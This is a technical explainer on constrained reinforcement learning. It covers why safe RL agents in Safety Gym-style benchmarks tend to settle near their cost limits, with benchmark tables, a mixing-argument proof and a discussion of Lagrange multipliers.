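# Why safe reinforcement learning agents settle close to their constraint limits

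## What does a cost limit ask of a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, and after each action it receives a number, the reward, which scores how well the task is going. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the agent incurs for unsafe states or actions, and limits the total cost it may incur. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) names robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare as promising uses, along with fine-tuning language models to limit harmful text without losing helpfulness.

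### A robot with a budget of 25

Most of the evidence comes from small simulated robots. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a suite of tasks for such robots. The example here is its Goal task, in which a robot drives across a flat floor to a marked spot. The simplest robot, Point, has one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. When the robot reaches the spot, it earns a bonus and the simulator picks a new spot elsewhere on the floor. Smaller rewards for progress towards each spot help the robot learn.

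The floor also has hazards, which are circles the robot can drive through without slowing down. Each time step has a cost of 1 inside a hazard and 0 outside.

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the simulator shuffles the layout and starts again. Ray and colleagues trained Point for ten million steps, or ten thousand episodes, with a cost limit of 25. The robot may therefore spend an average of 25 steps per episode inside hazards, or 2.5 per cent of its time.

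Training changes the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in sensor readings, including the directions and distances of goals and hazards, and outputs probabilities for the possible movements. The robot picks each movement at random according to those probabilities, so one policy can produce quite different drives on the same floor.

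The limit of 25 is a convention. Ray and colleagues left the choice of limit to the human designer, and their simulator doesn't set one. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the suite in *Safety-Gymnasium*, and researchers still train agents on it with a limit of 25. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses that limit over 1,000-step episodes, and *SGPC* (2026) uses it by default, with 15 and 5 as stricter settings.

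### The problem in symbols

Researchers usually write the task as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function and a limit, d. For a policy π, let J_r(π) be the expected total reward in an episode and J_c(π) the expected total cost. The problem is then:

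maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the condition is feasible, and the feasible policies together form the feasible set. Policies with J_c(π) exactly equal to d make up the constraint boundary. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the gap between the two quantities the residual:

δ(π) = J_c(π) − d.

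With a limit of 25, policies with average costs of 20, 25 and 31 have residuals of −5, 0 and +6. The residual is a difference in cost. As Fan and colleagues point out, it does not measure how far the network's parameters are from those of a policy on the boundary, and a small change in the parameters may change the cost a little or a lot.

Theoretical papers often discount future costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. A steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps without discounting, but only about 2.5 with γ = 0.99. A limit is therefore meaningful only if we know which sum it applies to. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, it applies to the undiscounted sum.

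The cost limit is only an upper bound. Policies with average costs of 3 and 24.9 both satisfy it, and the CMDP then ranks them by reward alone. Ray and colleagues defended this feature by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the limit marks this point. The designer has to judge whether a given limit actually does.

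A cost limit lets the designer state the acceptable cost directly and leaves the training method to work out how heavily to weigh cost against reward. The obvious alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty for each unit of cost and let the agent maximise what is left, but nobody knows beforehand which penalty will produce which level of safety. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* on a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe region. The robot collected its reward but incurred very high costs when the penalty was 1, while a penalty of 5 kept costs down but the robot never learned to earn any reward.

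### A limit on the average

J_c(π) is an expected value, averaged over the random layouts and the randomness in the robot's movements. A policy with a cost of 0 in three episodes out of four and 100 in the fourth averages exactly 25, so it is feasible.

Stricter conditions exist. Wachi and colleagues compare seven common ways of writing a safety constraint, of which the limit on expected total cost is among the most popular. A designer can instead require that:

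- the total stays at or below the limit in every episode, with probability 1, a condition that *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats as stricter than the usual one;
- the probability of ever entering an unsafe state stays below some small number;
- the cost stays at or below a threshold at every single step.

Ray and colleagues also mention a limit on conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. The per-step condition is by far the hardest to learn under, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), because it must hold whatever random events occur, and engineers often enforce it with a separate safety filter outside the learned policy.

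The expected total is popular largely because it is convenient. It has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so if both sums use the same discounting, an agent that trains on reward minus λ times cost is maximising J_r − λJ_c. Methods for ordinary reinforcement learning can be used almost unchanged.

### Two meanings of "near the boundary"

A policy is near the constraint boundary when its cost is close to the limit. This is easily confused with a robot being physically near the edge of a danger zone, which is how people usually picture a risky agent.

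Being physically close to a hazard does not imply being close to the cost limit, or the reverse. A robot that circles a hazard for the whole episode, one centimetre outside it, has a cost of 0 and a residual of −25, which is as far inside the limit as a policy can get. A robot that spends 25 steps crossing the middle of one hazard in every episode, and otherwise keeps well away from hazards, has a residual of 0, which is exactly at the limit.

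How closely an agent's position relates to its cost depends on the cost function. In the Goal task, a step at the centre of a hazard incurs the same cost as a step just inside the rim. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes hazards whose cost grows with how deep the agent goes, so position and cost are more closely related. In the Circle task of Ji and colleagues, the robot earns reward for following a circle that runs outside the permitted area, and the best path follows the area's edge for part of the way. A robot on that path may still incur no cost, despite being close to the boundary.

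When an agent settles close to its cost limit, the average cost of its policy is close to that limit. We can infer little from this alone about where a robot is at any moment.

### Policies during training and the policy at the end

Training produces a long sequence of policies. Each one controls the robot for a batch of episodes, and the training program then uses the results to update it into the next. Only the last policy is a candidate for use, but if the robot learns in the real world, every policy in the sequence can do damage.

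A method can meet the cost limit at the end of training and still break it often along the way. Achiam and colleagues noted that in methods with a learned penalty weight, only the policy at convergence is sure to satisfy the constraint. Ray and colleagues found that methods of this type more or less reliably enforce the limit by the end. But in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) reported that 48 per cent of the policies that such a method ran during training broke the limit on average cost on the easier version of Point's Goal task.

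The reverse can also happen. If cost averages 10 over the first 9,000 episodes of a run and 40 over the last 1,000, the average for the whole run is 13, which is comfortably within the limit, but the final policy is well outside it.

For this reason Ray and colleagues recommended separate measures: the final policy's average reward, its average cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. With a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that training episodes met the limit on average. They acknowledged that wild swings in cost can produce the same rate as steady behaviour.

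Most benchmark comparisons use only the final policy's reward and cost, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024). *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) also counts how often the agent exceeds the cost limit during training, after the first 30 per cent of the run.

A final average of 24.5 can describe either a single policy or the last part of a training run. Belouadah and colleagues summarise the last 100 rounds of training, so their final figures cover several slightly different policies. *SGPC* uses separate evaluation episodes for each trained policy.

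### How training moves a policy

The policy network contains thousands of adjustable numbers called parameters. After each batch of episodes, the training program estimates two directions in parameter space. Expected reward rises fastest along the reward gradient g_r, and expected cost rises fastest along the cost gradient g_c. A small step of size α in some direction v changes expected reward by about α(g_r · v) and expected cost by about α(g_c · v). The dot product is large when two directions point the same way and negative when they point in opposing ways.

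If g_r · g_c is positive, a step along the reward gradient also raises cost. One would expect this on a floor where the quickest way to the next goal crosses a hazard.

These estimates come from episodes run with the current policy, and they become unreliable for policies that behave very differently. Many methods therefore impose a trust region, a cap on how far one update may change the policy. The change is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the new action probabilities with the old ones, averaged over the states the robot visited. The cap reduces the estimation error but does not remove it. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far the next policy's cost can exceed d under their theoretical update, and this bound shrinks as the trust region does.

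Within this scheme the main families of method differ in how they bring the limit in:

- Trust-region methods, such as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), look within the trust region for the update that most improves predicted reward while predicted cost stays within the limit.
- Switching methods, such as CRPO, take a step to raise reward when the current policy is within the limit and a step to lower cost when it is not.
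- Learned-multiplier methods, also called Lagrangian or primal–dual methods, subtract a weighted cost from the reward, and raise the weight when average cost is above the limit and lower it when it is below.
- Barrier methods add a penalty that grows without bound as the predicted cost approaches the limit.

The families overlap in practice. CPO also switches to an update that only lowers cost when a bad update has left the policy so far over the limit that no step in the trust region would satisfy the constraint.

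### The puzzle

With a limit of d = 25, average costs of 10 and 24 satisfy the condition J_c ≤ d equally well. Even so, Achiam and colleagues reported in 2017 that CPO drove the constrained quantity "almost directly to the limit" in all their experiments, and many final averages in later benchmarks are within a point or two of 25, on either side. Fan and colleagues, however, write that standard gradient-based methods "often settle in the feasible interior", and they designed their method to correct this.

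One possible reason agents settle close to the limit is the task itself. If hazards stand between the robot and its goals, driving around them takes time, so a robot that incurs cost up to the limit can reach more goals than one that stays at half the limit. The best allowed policy is then at the limit, and any method good enough to find it will end up there.

Sikchi and colleagues offer a different explanation, backtracking, for why CPO and a related method settle near the limit. Updates meant to increase reward also raise the cost until the policy breaks the limit. Updates that only lower cost then bring the policy back within the limit, and the reward updates resume. Training repeats this cycle, so the average cost hovers around the limit.

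A third mechanism may be the learned multiplier, which works like a thermostat. The weight on cost rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, so a positive weight can settle only where the average cost equals the limit. Because the correction arrives late, the cost oscillates around the limit, as Belouadah and colleagues describe.

More than one of these causes may be at work in the same training run, and what an average cost near 25 implies about the policy depends on the cause. If it is the task, the average is a sign that the policy makes good use of the cost it is allowed. But backtracking or a learned multiplier could hold a mediocre policy at the same average.

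## How close to their limits do trained agents settle?

The earliest evidence dates from 2017 and is now mainly of historical interest. Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on three simulated bodies: a point mass, a four-legged robot (the "ant") and a simple humanoid. All three trained on Circle, the circular run from the fixed-penalty experiment. The point mass and the ant also trained on Gather, where the agent collected green apples while avoiding red bombs. Achiam and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds on the point-mass tasks and ten on the others. A seed fixes the random numbers a run uses, so each repeat takes a different course.

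CPO brought cost almost exactly to the limit on both point-mass tasks, but only approximately on the three harder tasks. Agents trained without any limit ended with costs above it, which confirms that the limit constrained the other agents. A learned-multiplier method usually met the limit by the end of training but often overshot or undershot it earlier. In the Circle task, for example, the ant's cost stayed roughly within the limit until the ant learned to run, and then spiked.

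In four of the five tasks, however, the curves do not show the plain cost. As a safety factor, Achiam and colleagues added to each step's cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, and CPO held the sum to the limit. The estimate is never negative, so when the sum is at the limit, the plain cost is at or below the limit. The experiments are good evidence that CPO can hold the quantity it constrains at a chosen level, but weaker evidence about how close the plain cost came to the limit.

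### Twelve methods on nine tasks

Later benchmarks give final costs as numbers. In 2026, Belouadah and colleagues compared their method, CSPO, with eleven others, training each for ten million steps from five seeds with a cost limit of 25. Four of the nine tasks are navigation tasks, in which a robot must reach targets and avoid unsafe regions. The other five are locomotion tasks, which reward a simulated body for moving forwards and add cost when it moves too fast.

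The table shows the final average cost for six of the methods. Each figure covers the last 100 of 500 training rounds (epochs) and is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the values.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPPO-PID | C-TRPO | IPO | EPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Navigation* | | | | | | |
| PointGoal | 22.0 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 27.5 | 24.6 | 23.7 |
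| PointButton | 24.1 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 24.3 | 24.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.8 | 24.6 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 25.2 | 24.0 |
| CarButton | 25.8 | 32.7 | 34.8 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 23.4 |
| *Locomotion* | | | | | | |
| Ant | 24.3 | 25.3 | 18.0 | 26.6 | 13.9 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 25.5 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 30.4 | 13.1 | 18.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 24.6 | 24.2 | 15.3 | 23.8 | 10.9 | 15.5 |
| Hopper | 22.6 | 21.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
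| Swimmer | 30.5 | 24.7 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 19.2 | 4.8 |

PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID, which both learn a multiplier, best fit the pattern of settling near the limit, though they settle on both sides of it. PPO-Lagrangian ends between 22.0 and 30.5, finishing above the limit on four of the nine tasks. CPPO-PID, which adjusts its multiplier with a type of controller common in engineering, ends within 1.4 of the limit on seven tasks but nearly 8 above it on CarButton.

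IPO is a barrier method, so its penalty should keep the policy away from the limit, but the policy ends above the limit on eight of the nine tasks. Belouadah and colleagues note that IPO needs to start from a feasible policy.

The other three methods' results depend heavily on the kind of task. EPO, which uses a separate neural network to set its penalty on cost, ends between 24 and 25 on navigation but between 11 and 19 on locomotion. C-TRPO, which builds a barrier into the trust region, ends between 15 and 23 on locomotion but exceeds the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, by as much as 10. CSPO stays within the limit on every task, ending between 23.4 and 24.4 on navigation and between 4.8 and 24.5 on locomotion. Part of that difference may come from its settings, because Belouadah and colleagues gave CSPO a much stronger correction for violations on locomotion tasks than on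 navigation.

CPO, the method behind the 2017 observation, no longer looks especially precise compared with these other methods. It ends at 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3 on three of the navigation tasks and at exactly 25.0 on PointButton. Its locomotion results include 18.3 on Humanoid, 19.6 on Ant and 28.1 on Hopper.

An agent can have an average cost near the limit and still have learned the task poorly. On Hopper, IPO's agents average a cost of 27.1 and a reward of only 186, while CSPO's agents average a cost of 7.1 and a reward of 1,692, the highest reward of the six methods.

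### Does the cost follow the limit?

Nearly all these experiments use a limit of 25, so a final cost near 25 could in principle be a coincidence: perhaps a competent robot on these floors simply spends about 25 steps in hazards. Changing the limit tests this. *SGPC* includes such a test, for methods that are off-policy, meaning that they also learn from stored experience collected by earlier policies. Its figures come from 500 evaluation episodes after training, 100 for each of five seeds. On PointGoal, the average costs were:

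| Method | Limit 5 | Limit 15 | Limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 5.1 | 11.7 | 21.3 |
| TD3-Lag | 4.1 | 15.8 | 24.1 |
| SAC-PID | 2.9 | 8.7 | 26.5 |
| TD3-PID | 3.4 | 11.5 | 23.1 |
| CVPO | 7.3 | 17.8 | 24.9 |
| SAC-SGPC | 1.8 | 4.1 | 12.6 |
| TD3-SGPC | 3.0 | 6.3 | 9.6 |

The first four methods learn a multiplier, while CVPO combines a trust region with a constrained optimisation step. The costs of all five rise with the limit, some of them tracking it closely, which rules out coincidence on PointGoal, at least for these methods. The costs of the two SGPC variants also rise with the limit, but they end at half of it or less when the limit is 15 or 25. Over all eight tasks with a limit of 25, the variants' average costs range from 0 to 15.6.

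The results on Hopper are very different. TD3-Lag's average cost is 390 with a limit of 5, 7 with a limit of 15 and 73 with a limit of 25, while SAC-Lag's falls from 33 to 23 to 17 as the limit loosens. On the other tasks, with a limit of 25, the final costs of the four multiplier methods also vary far more on locomotion (0.5 to 195) than on navigation (16.5 to 27.3).

These agents trained for only one to three million steps, so some of the scatter may come from unfinished training. With equally short training, CPO's agents average 35.2 on Ant, compared with 19.6 in the longer runs by Belouadah and colleagues, and their learning curves were still improving on several tasks.

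### The same method in different studies

If a method consistently settled just inside or just outside the limit, different research teams should find it on the same side. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) ran several of the same methods as Belouadah and colleagues on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, six of which appear in both studies. They also used a limit of 25, ten million training steps and five seeds.

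On CarButton, CPPO-PID's final cost is 23.8 in the earlier study and 32.7 in the later one. PPO-Lagrangian's cost instead falls between the two studies, from 39.2 to 25.8 on CarButton and from 38.8 to 22.6 on Hopper. For both of the earlier PPO-Lagrangian figures, the spread between runs is nearly as large as the average or larger, so one or two bad runs could account for much of the gap. The method of averaging probably contributes too. Milosevic and colleagues report cost at the end of training, so the figure for an oscillating agent depends on where it is in its swing at that point. Averaging over 100 epochs brings the figure closer to the level around which the agent oscillates.

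C-TRPO's results are steadier in the 2025 study, ending between 12 and 18 on the four locomotion tasks, again well inside the limit. CPO ends above the limit on five of the eight tasks, though by less than 1 on two of them. C3PO, the study's new method, is designed to approach the limit gradually from inside, but it ends far below the limit on Humanoid, at 1.2, and above it on CarButton, at 53.4.

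*CRAX*, the largest of these comparisons, gives more support to the idea that agents settle inside the limit. It covers eight tasks at three difficulty levels, or 24 combinations, with ten seeds and 500 million training steps, fifty times as many steps as in the two studies above. A method counts as safe on a combination if its average cost over 128 evaluation episodes is below 25. PPO-Lagrangian is safe on 23 of the 24, the related FOCOPS on 20, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier on 19, and the switching method CRPO on 14. The costs of the first three stayed close to the limit under most of the training settings tested. "Just inside" is therefore a fair description of PPO-Lagrangian here. The longer training may be part of the reason, but the tasks and software also differ.

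PPO-Lagrangian can also end up well above its limit. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports a test on a car task from another benchmark, Bullet-Safety-Gym, with three seeds and short training runs of one or two million steps. The average cost was 36.1, apparently against the same limit of 25. Only 20.8 per cent of episodes exceeded the limit, but some of them had costs high enough to pull up the average.

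### How often training runs go over

Belouadah and colleagues report two measures of violations during training. The violation frequency is the share of epochs whose average cost is above the limit, and the time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit.

Their figures for Ant show why both measures are useful. PPO-Lagrangian and CSPO had nearly the same final cost (24.3 and 24.5) and number of epochs in violation (122 and 123). If these counts leave out the first 30 per cent of training, as violation frequency does, they cover about 350 epochs, and both agents were over the limit about 35 per cent of the time. But PPO-Lagrangian took an average of 14 epochs to recover, and CSPO took 5. An epoch is 20,000 steps, or 20 full-length episodes, so CSPO recovered about 180 episodes sooner from each violation on average.

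Across the nine tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's average recovery time ranges from 5 to 26 epochs and CSPO's from 2 to 8. CPPO-PID's final cost is usually within a point or so of the limit, but its cost keeps crossing the limit instead of settling, and it violates the limit for 108 to 148 epochs on every task.

Some of these crossings must be measurement noise. On PointGoal, the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of about 22 to 24 for the multiplier methods in *SGPC*, so an average of 20 episodes has a standard error of roughly 5. A policy whose true expected cost stayed at 22, the level at which PPO-Lagrangian ends on this task, would therefore appear to break the limit in nearly 30 per cent of epochs. The observed figure is about 32 per cent.

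The recovery times suggest that noise is not the whole explanation. If each epoch independently had a 30 per cent chance of appearing over the limit, a violation would last 1.4 epochs on average, but PPO-Lagrangian's violations on PointGoal last 7.1. The policy itself must be drifting over the limit and staying there for a while, unless the training software averages cost over several epochs, so that one bad batch of episodes affects several readings.

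### Agents that stop well inside

Fan and colleagues claim that standard methods often stop inside the limit. To support this, they compared their own method, BSPG, with CRPO and ESPO on the easier version of PointGoal. ESPO combines the reward and cost gradients according to the angle between them. BSPG kept cost near the limit and earned the highest reward, while CRPO and ESPO settled well inside the limit.

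To measure this, they propose boundary proximity, the distance between the measured average cost Ĉ and the limit:

boundary proximity = |Ĉ − d|.

Boundary proximity doesn't show whether a policy is above or below its cost limit. With a limit of 25, average costs of 20 and 30 both give a value of 5. Fan and colleagues interpret a smaller value as fuller use of the allowed cost, which is correct for a policy within the limit, but for a policy over the limit it means a smaller violation. The measure can therefore be interpreted only alongside the signed residual, or at least the average cost, which Fan and colleagues also plot.

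One task is enough to refute the claim that every method ends at the limit, but not to show how often methods stop short. Fan and colleagues caution that the result does not imply a general ranking. They present it as curves and do not state final costs or the number of seeds in the text, so the size of the gap is also uncertain.

CRPO does not always settle below the limit. In *CRAX*, its average cost is at or above the limit on 10 of the 24 combinations. PointGoal does not always produce interior results either, since the six methods in the first table end between 22.0 and 27.5 on that task. The interior result probably depends on the method, settings and task together.

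The locomotion tasks give better evidence that some agents settle well inside their limits. Agents trained with C-TRPO do so on most of the locomotion tasks in one study and on all four in another. Agents trained with EPO do so on all five in the study by Belouadah and colleagues.

### Just inside, around, above or well inside?

The table below gives a rough count of each outcome, where "near" means within 2.5 (10 per cent) of the limit. The first column covers the 54 results in the first table, and the second covers 40 results from the 2025 study, for CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CPPO-PID, C-TRPO and C3PO on eight tasks.

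| Final average cost | Belouadah and colleagues | Milosevic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Below 22.5 (well inside) | 15 | 17 |
| 22.5 to 25 (just inside) | 19 | 7 |
| Above 25, up to 27.5 (just above) | 12 | 5 |
| Above 27.5 (well above) | 8 | 11 |

About a third of the results in the first study, and fewer than a fifth in the second, are just inside the limit. The broader group of results near the limit includes only 31 of 54 in the first study and 12 of 40 in the second. These shares do not estimate what a typical agent would do, because the methods are a selection and several are new designs intended to behave differently from the standard ones. The results do show that agents commonly end close to the limit, with many exceptions.

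In the first study, the results that aren't near the limit differ by type of task. On navigation tasks, 17 of 24 results are near the limit, and six of the other seven are well above it. On locomotion tasks, in which robots walk or swim, 14 of 30 are near the limit, and 14 of the other 16 are well below it. The tasks a researcher chooses could therefore affect whether they worry more about agents exceeding the limit or stopping well short of it.

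The learned-multiplier methods settle around the limit, and it is often impossible to tell which side they are on. Belouadah and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval for each final cost, and for PPO-Lagrangian that interval includes the limit of 25 on seven of the nine tasks. For CSPO, the results suggest that it settles just inside the limit on Ant and the four navigation tasks, where the whole interval lies below 25.

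Averages over five seeds are also imprecise. With five seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for an agent's final score in *CRAX* is the average plus or minus 22 per cent. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than twenty because the first few runs happened to have similar scores. If final costs vary about as much between runs, a gap of one or two points between an average and its limit will often be too small to interpret.

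## Why does the best allowed policy usually spend the whole budget?

Of the possible explanations, the one based on the task itself has a proof. If earning the highest possible reward would exceed the cost limit d, the best allowed policy has an average cost of exactly d. Fan and colleagues prove this as the starting point for their boundary-seeking method, building on the theory in Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999).

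### One choice per episode

Suppose each episode consists of a single choice. The safe option has reward 1 and cost 0, the risky option has reward 3 and cost 50, and the cost limit is 25. A policy is then just a probability p of choosing the risky option, so

J_r = 1 + 2p and J_c = 50p.

Reward rises with p, so the best allowed policy has the largest p that keeps the average cost within 25. That is p = 0.5, which gives an average reward of 2 and an average cost of exactly 25, although each episode has a cost of either 0 or 50.

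An agent that takes the risky option 30 per cent of the time also meets the limit, with an average reward of 1.6 and an average cost of 15. But it leaves 10 units of its budget unused, so it could earn more reward by taking the risky option more often.

### Counting visits

The argument is easy here because reward and cost are both linear in p. In episodes with more than one decision, they are usually not linear in a policy's action probabilities, let alone in a neural network's parameters.

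A slightly larger example shows the difficulty. A robot starts each episode at a junction, where turning left leads to the safe option. Turning right leads to a second junction. A right turn there leads to the risky option, and a left turn leads to a dead end with no reward and no cost. If the robot turns right with probability p at the first junction and q at the second, then

J_r = 1 − p + 3pq and J_c = 50pq.

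A cautious policy that always turns left (p = q = 0) has reward 1 and cost 0. A bold policy that always turns right (p = q = 1) has reward 3 and cost 50. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy with p = q = 0.5, whose reward of 1.25 and cost of 12.5 are both below the midpoints, which are 2 and 25. Under this policy, the robot ends up in the dead end a quarter of the time, which never happens under either original policy.

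The solution is to average how often the policies visit each state and take each action there. These frequencies make up a policy's occupancy measure. For episodes of fixed length, *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) defines it as the expected number of visits to state s with action a at time step t. If we write this as ρ_t(s, a), the expected cost of an episode is

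J_c(π) = Σ ρ_t(s, a) c(s, a),

summed over all time steps, states and actions. Expected reward has the same form, with r in place of c. The policy changes only the frequencies, because the task fixes the reward and cost of each visit. Both totals are therefore linear in the occupancy measure. In the Goal task, the sum is simply the expected number of steps in hazards.

The robot could average the visits of the cautious and bold policies by tossing a coin before each episode and following one of them throughout. It would then have an average reward of 2 and an average cost of 25. That scheme requires the robot to remember the toss, but an ordinary policy can produce the same visits. Its probability of taking action a in state s is the share of visits to s that involve a:

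π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_b ρ(s, b), where b runs over all the actions.

The agent turns right on half of its visits to the first junction, so p = 0.5. Only the bold policy reaches the second junction, and it always turns right there, so q = 1. Putting these values into the formulas gives a reward of 2 and a cost of 25, as required.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020), a blog post that explains results from Altman's book, proves that this conversion works for any policy in the discounted problem, including one that uses the whole history of an episode. With fixed-length episodes, the conversion applies separately at each time step, so the resulting policy may need to depend on the time step.

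Not every set of frequencies is possible, since the robot can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. For discounted problems, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, write this condition as

Σ_a ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, P is the probability of moving to s, and the sum on the right runs over all previous states and actions. These equations are linear, so any weighted average of two possible occupancy measures is also possible. In other words, the set is convex. The whole CMDP becomes a linear program, in which we maximise a linear function under linear constraints. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) credits this equivalence to Theorem 3.3 of Altman's book.

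### The proof

Fan and colleagues study discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions. They prove that if at least one policy meets the limit, and every policy with the highest possible reward has an average cost above d, then every best allowed policy has J_c = d.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some best allowed policy π* has an average cost below d. Let π_r be a policy with the highest reward when there is no limit.

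1. π_r earns strictly more than π*. It cannot earn less, because no policy earns more than π_r. If the two earned the same, π* would be a policy with the highest possible reward that also meets the limit, and by assumption there is none.
2. Mix the two occupancy measures, giving a weight of m to π_r and 1 − m to π*. Since the set of occupancy measures is convex, some policy has exactly these visit frequencies.
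3. By linearity, the mixed policy's reward is (1 − m)J_r(π*) + mJ_r(π_r). This is higher than J_r(π*) for any m above 0.
4. Its cost is J_c(π*) + m[J_c(π_r) − J_c(π*)], which is within the limit if m is at most (d − J_c(π*)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π*)). This fraction is positive because π* has unused budget.
5. A small enough m therefore gives an allowed policy that earns more than π*, so π* was not the best allowed policy after all.

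In the single-choice example, a policy that chooses the risky option 30 per cent of the time has a cost of 15, and the policy that always chooses it has a cost of 50. With a budget of 25, the largest weight m that a mixture can give the always-risky policy is (25 − 15)/(50 − 15), or 2/7. That mixture has a cost of 25 and a reward of 1.6 + (2/7) × 1.4 = 2, and it is the best allowed policy.

The same steps work for undiscounted totals over fixed-length episodes, because those are also linear in visit frequencies. Fan and colleagues' theorem does not cover the continuous states and actions of simulated robots, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses the same mixing argument for continuous tasks with discounting. It proves that the best allowed reward is a concave function of the limit, so each extra unit of allowed cost adds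 no more reward than the one before.

The best achievable reward is a concave function of the cost limit. If raising the limit above d would still increase that reward, then every increase up to d must have increased it too. Any policy whose cost is below d therefore gets less reward than the best policy allowed at d, so the best policy must spend the whole budget.

### The limit has a price

The Lagrange multiplier λ, also called the shadow price, is the extra reward the agent can get from one more unit of allowed cost. In the single-choice example, that extra unit lets the agent choose the risky option 2 percentage points more often. Each percentage point adds 0.02 to the average reward, so λ is 0.04 reward per unit of cost.

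| Limit | Probability of risky option | Reward | Cost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 40 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 50 | anything from 0 to 0.04 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 50 | 0 |

The table illustrates a general rule called complementary slackness:

λ(J_c − d) = 0.

At least one of the two factors must be zero. If the best policy leaves some budget unused, more budget would not help, so the multiplier is zero. If the multiplier is positive, the best policy uses the whole budget. The reverse does not hold, because a constraint can be active and still have a multiplier of zero, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. With a limit of 50, for example, the agent spends its whole budget but would gain nothing from more.

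The rate at which the best reward rises with the limit is only reliable for small changes, and it assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the new limit. Raising the limit from 25 to 30 increases the best reward by 0.2, or 0.04 per unit. At that rate, raising it from 25 to 75 would add 2, but the actual gain is only 1, because the agent already takes the risky option every time at a limit of 50.

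The multiplier λ also determines how close to the limit a nearly optimal policy must be. Because the best reward is concave in the limit, a policy that leaves s units of budget unused earns at least λs less than the best allowed policy. If λ is 0.04, a policy within 0.1 of the best reward can be at most 2.5 units inside the limit. If λ is 0.001, this bound doesn't rule out a policy within 0.1 of the best reward that leaves the entire budget of 25 unused. When λ is low, an agent may therefore settle well inside the limit and lose very little reward.

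Training the agent to maximise J_r − λJ_c, with a fixed penalty λ, does not reliably find the best allowed policy. In the example, when λ is 0.03, the risky option is worth 1.5 and the safe option 1, so the agent always takes the risk. When λ is 0.05, the risky option is worth only 0.5, so the agent never takes it. When λ is exactly 0.04, both options are worth 1, so every policy is equally good, including one with an average cost of 50.

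Szepesvári warns against this shortcut, as do Moskovitz and colleagues. With the right multiplier, the best allowed policy gets the highest score, but other policies usually tie with it. Training methods that learn a multiplier therefore need another way to bring the agent to the limit.

### When the best policy stops short

The boundary result fails if some policy with the highest possible reward already stays within the limit. With a limit of 60 in the single-choice example, the best policy has a cost of 50 and leaves 10 of the budget unused. The same would happen on a floor where no hazard lies between the robot and its goals. If several policies tie for the highest reward, those within the limit are equally good, whatever their cost.

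A simple check is to train an agent with no limit and see whether its cost ends up above d, as Achiam and colleagues did in their experiments. Even a cost above d is not conclusive, because the training may not have found the policy with the highest reward.

The result can also fail when the policy network cannot represent the best policy. In the single-choice example, an agent that cannot randomise has only two policies, and only the safe one is allowed. That policy has a cost of 0 and a reward of 1, half the reward of an agent that can randomise.

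Szepesvári gives a similar example with two states, in which the constraint is a second reward that must average at least zero. The agent can stay in the left state or move right, which increases the main reward but reduces the second. If three-quarters of episodes start on the left, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3. Its main reward is 0.5, and its second reward is exactly at the threshold. The only allowed policy without randomness always stays, and its main reward of 0.25 is the lowest any policy can get.

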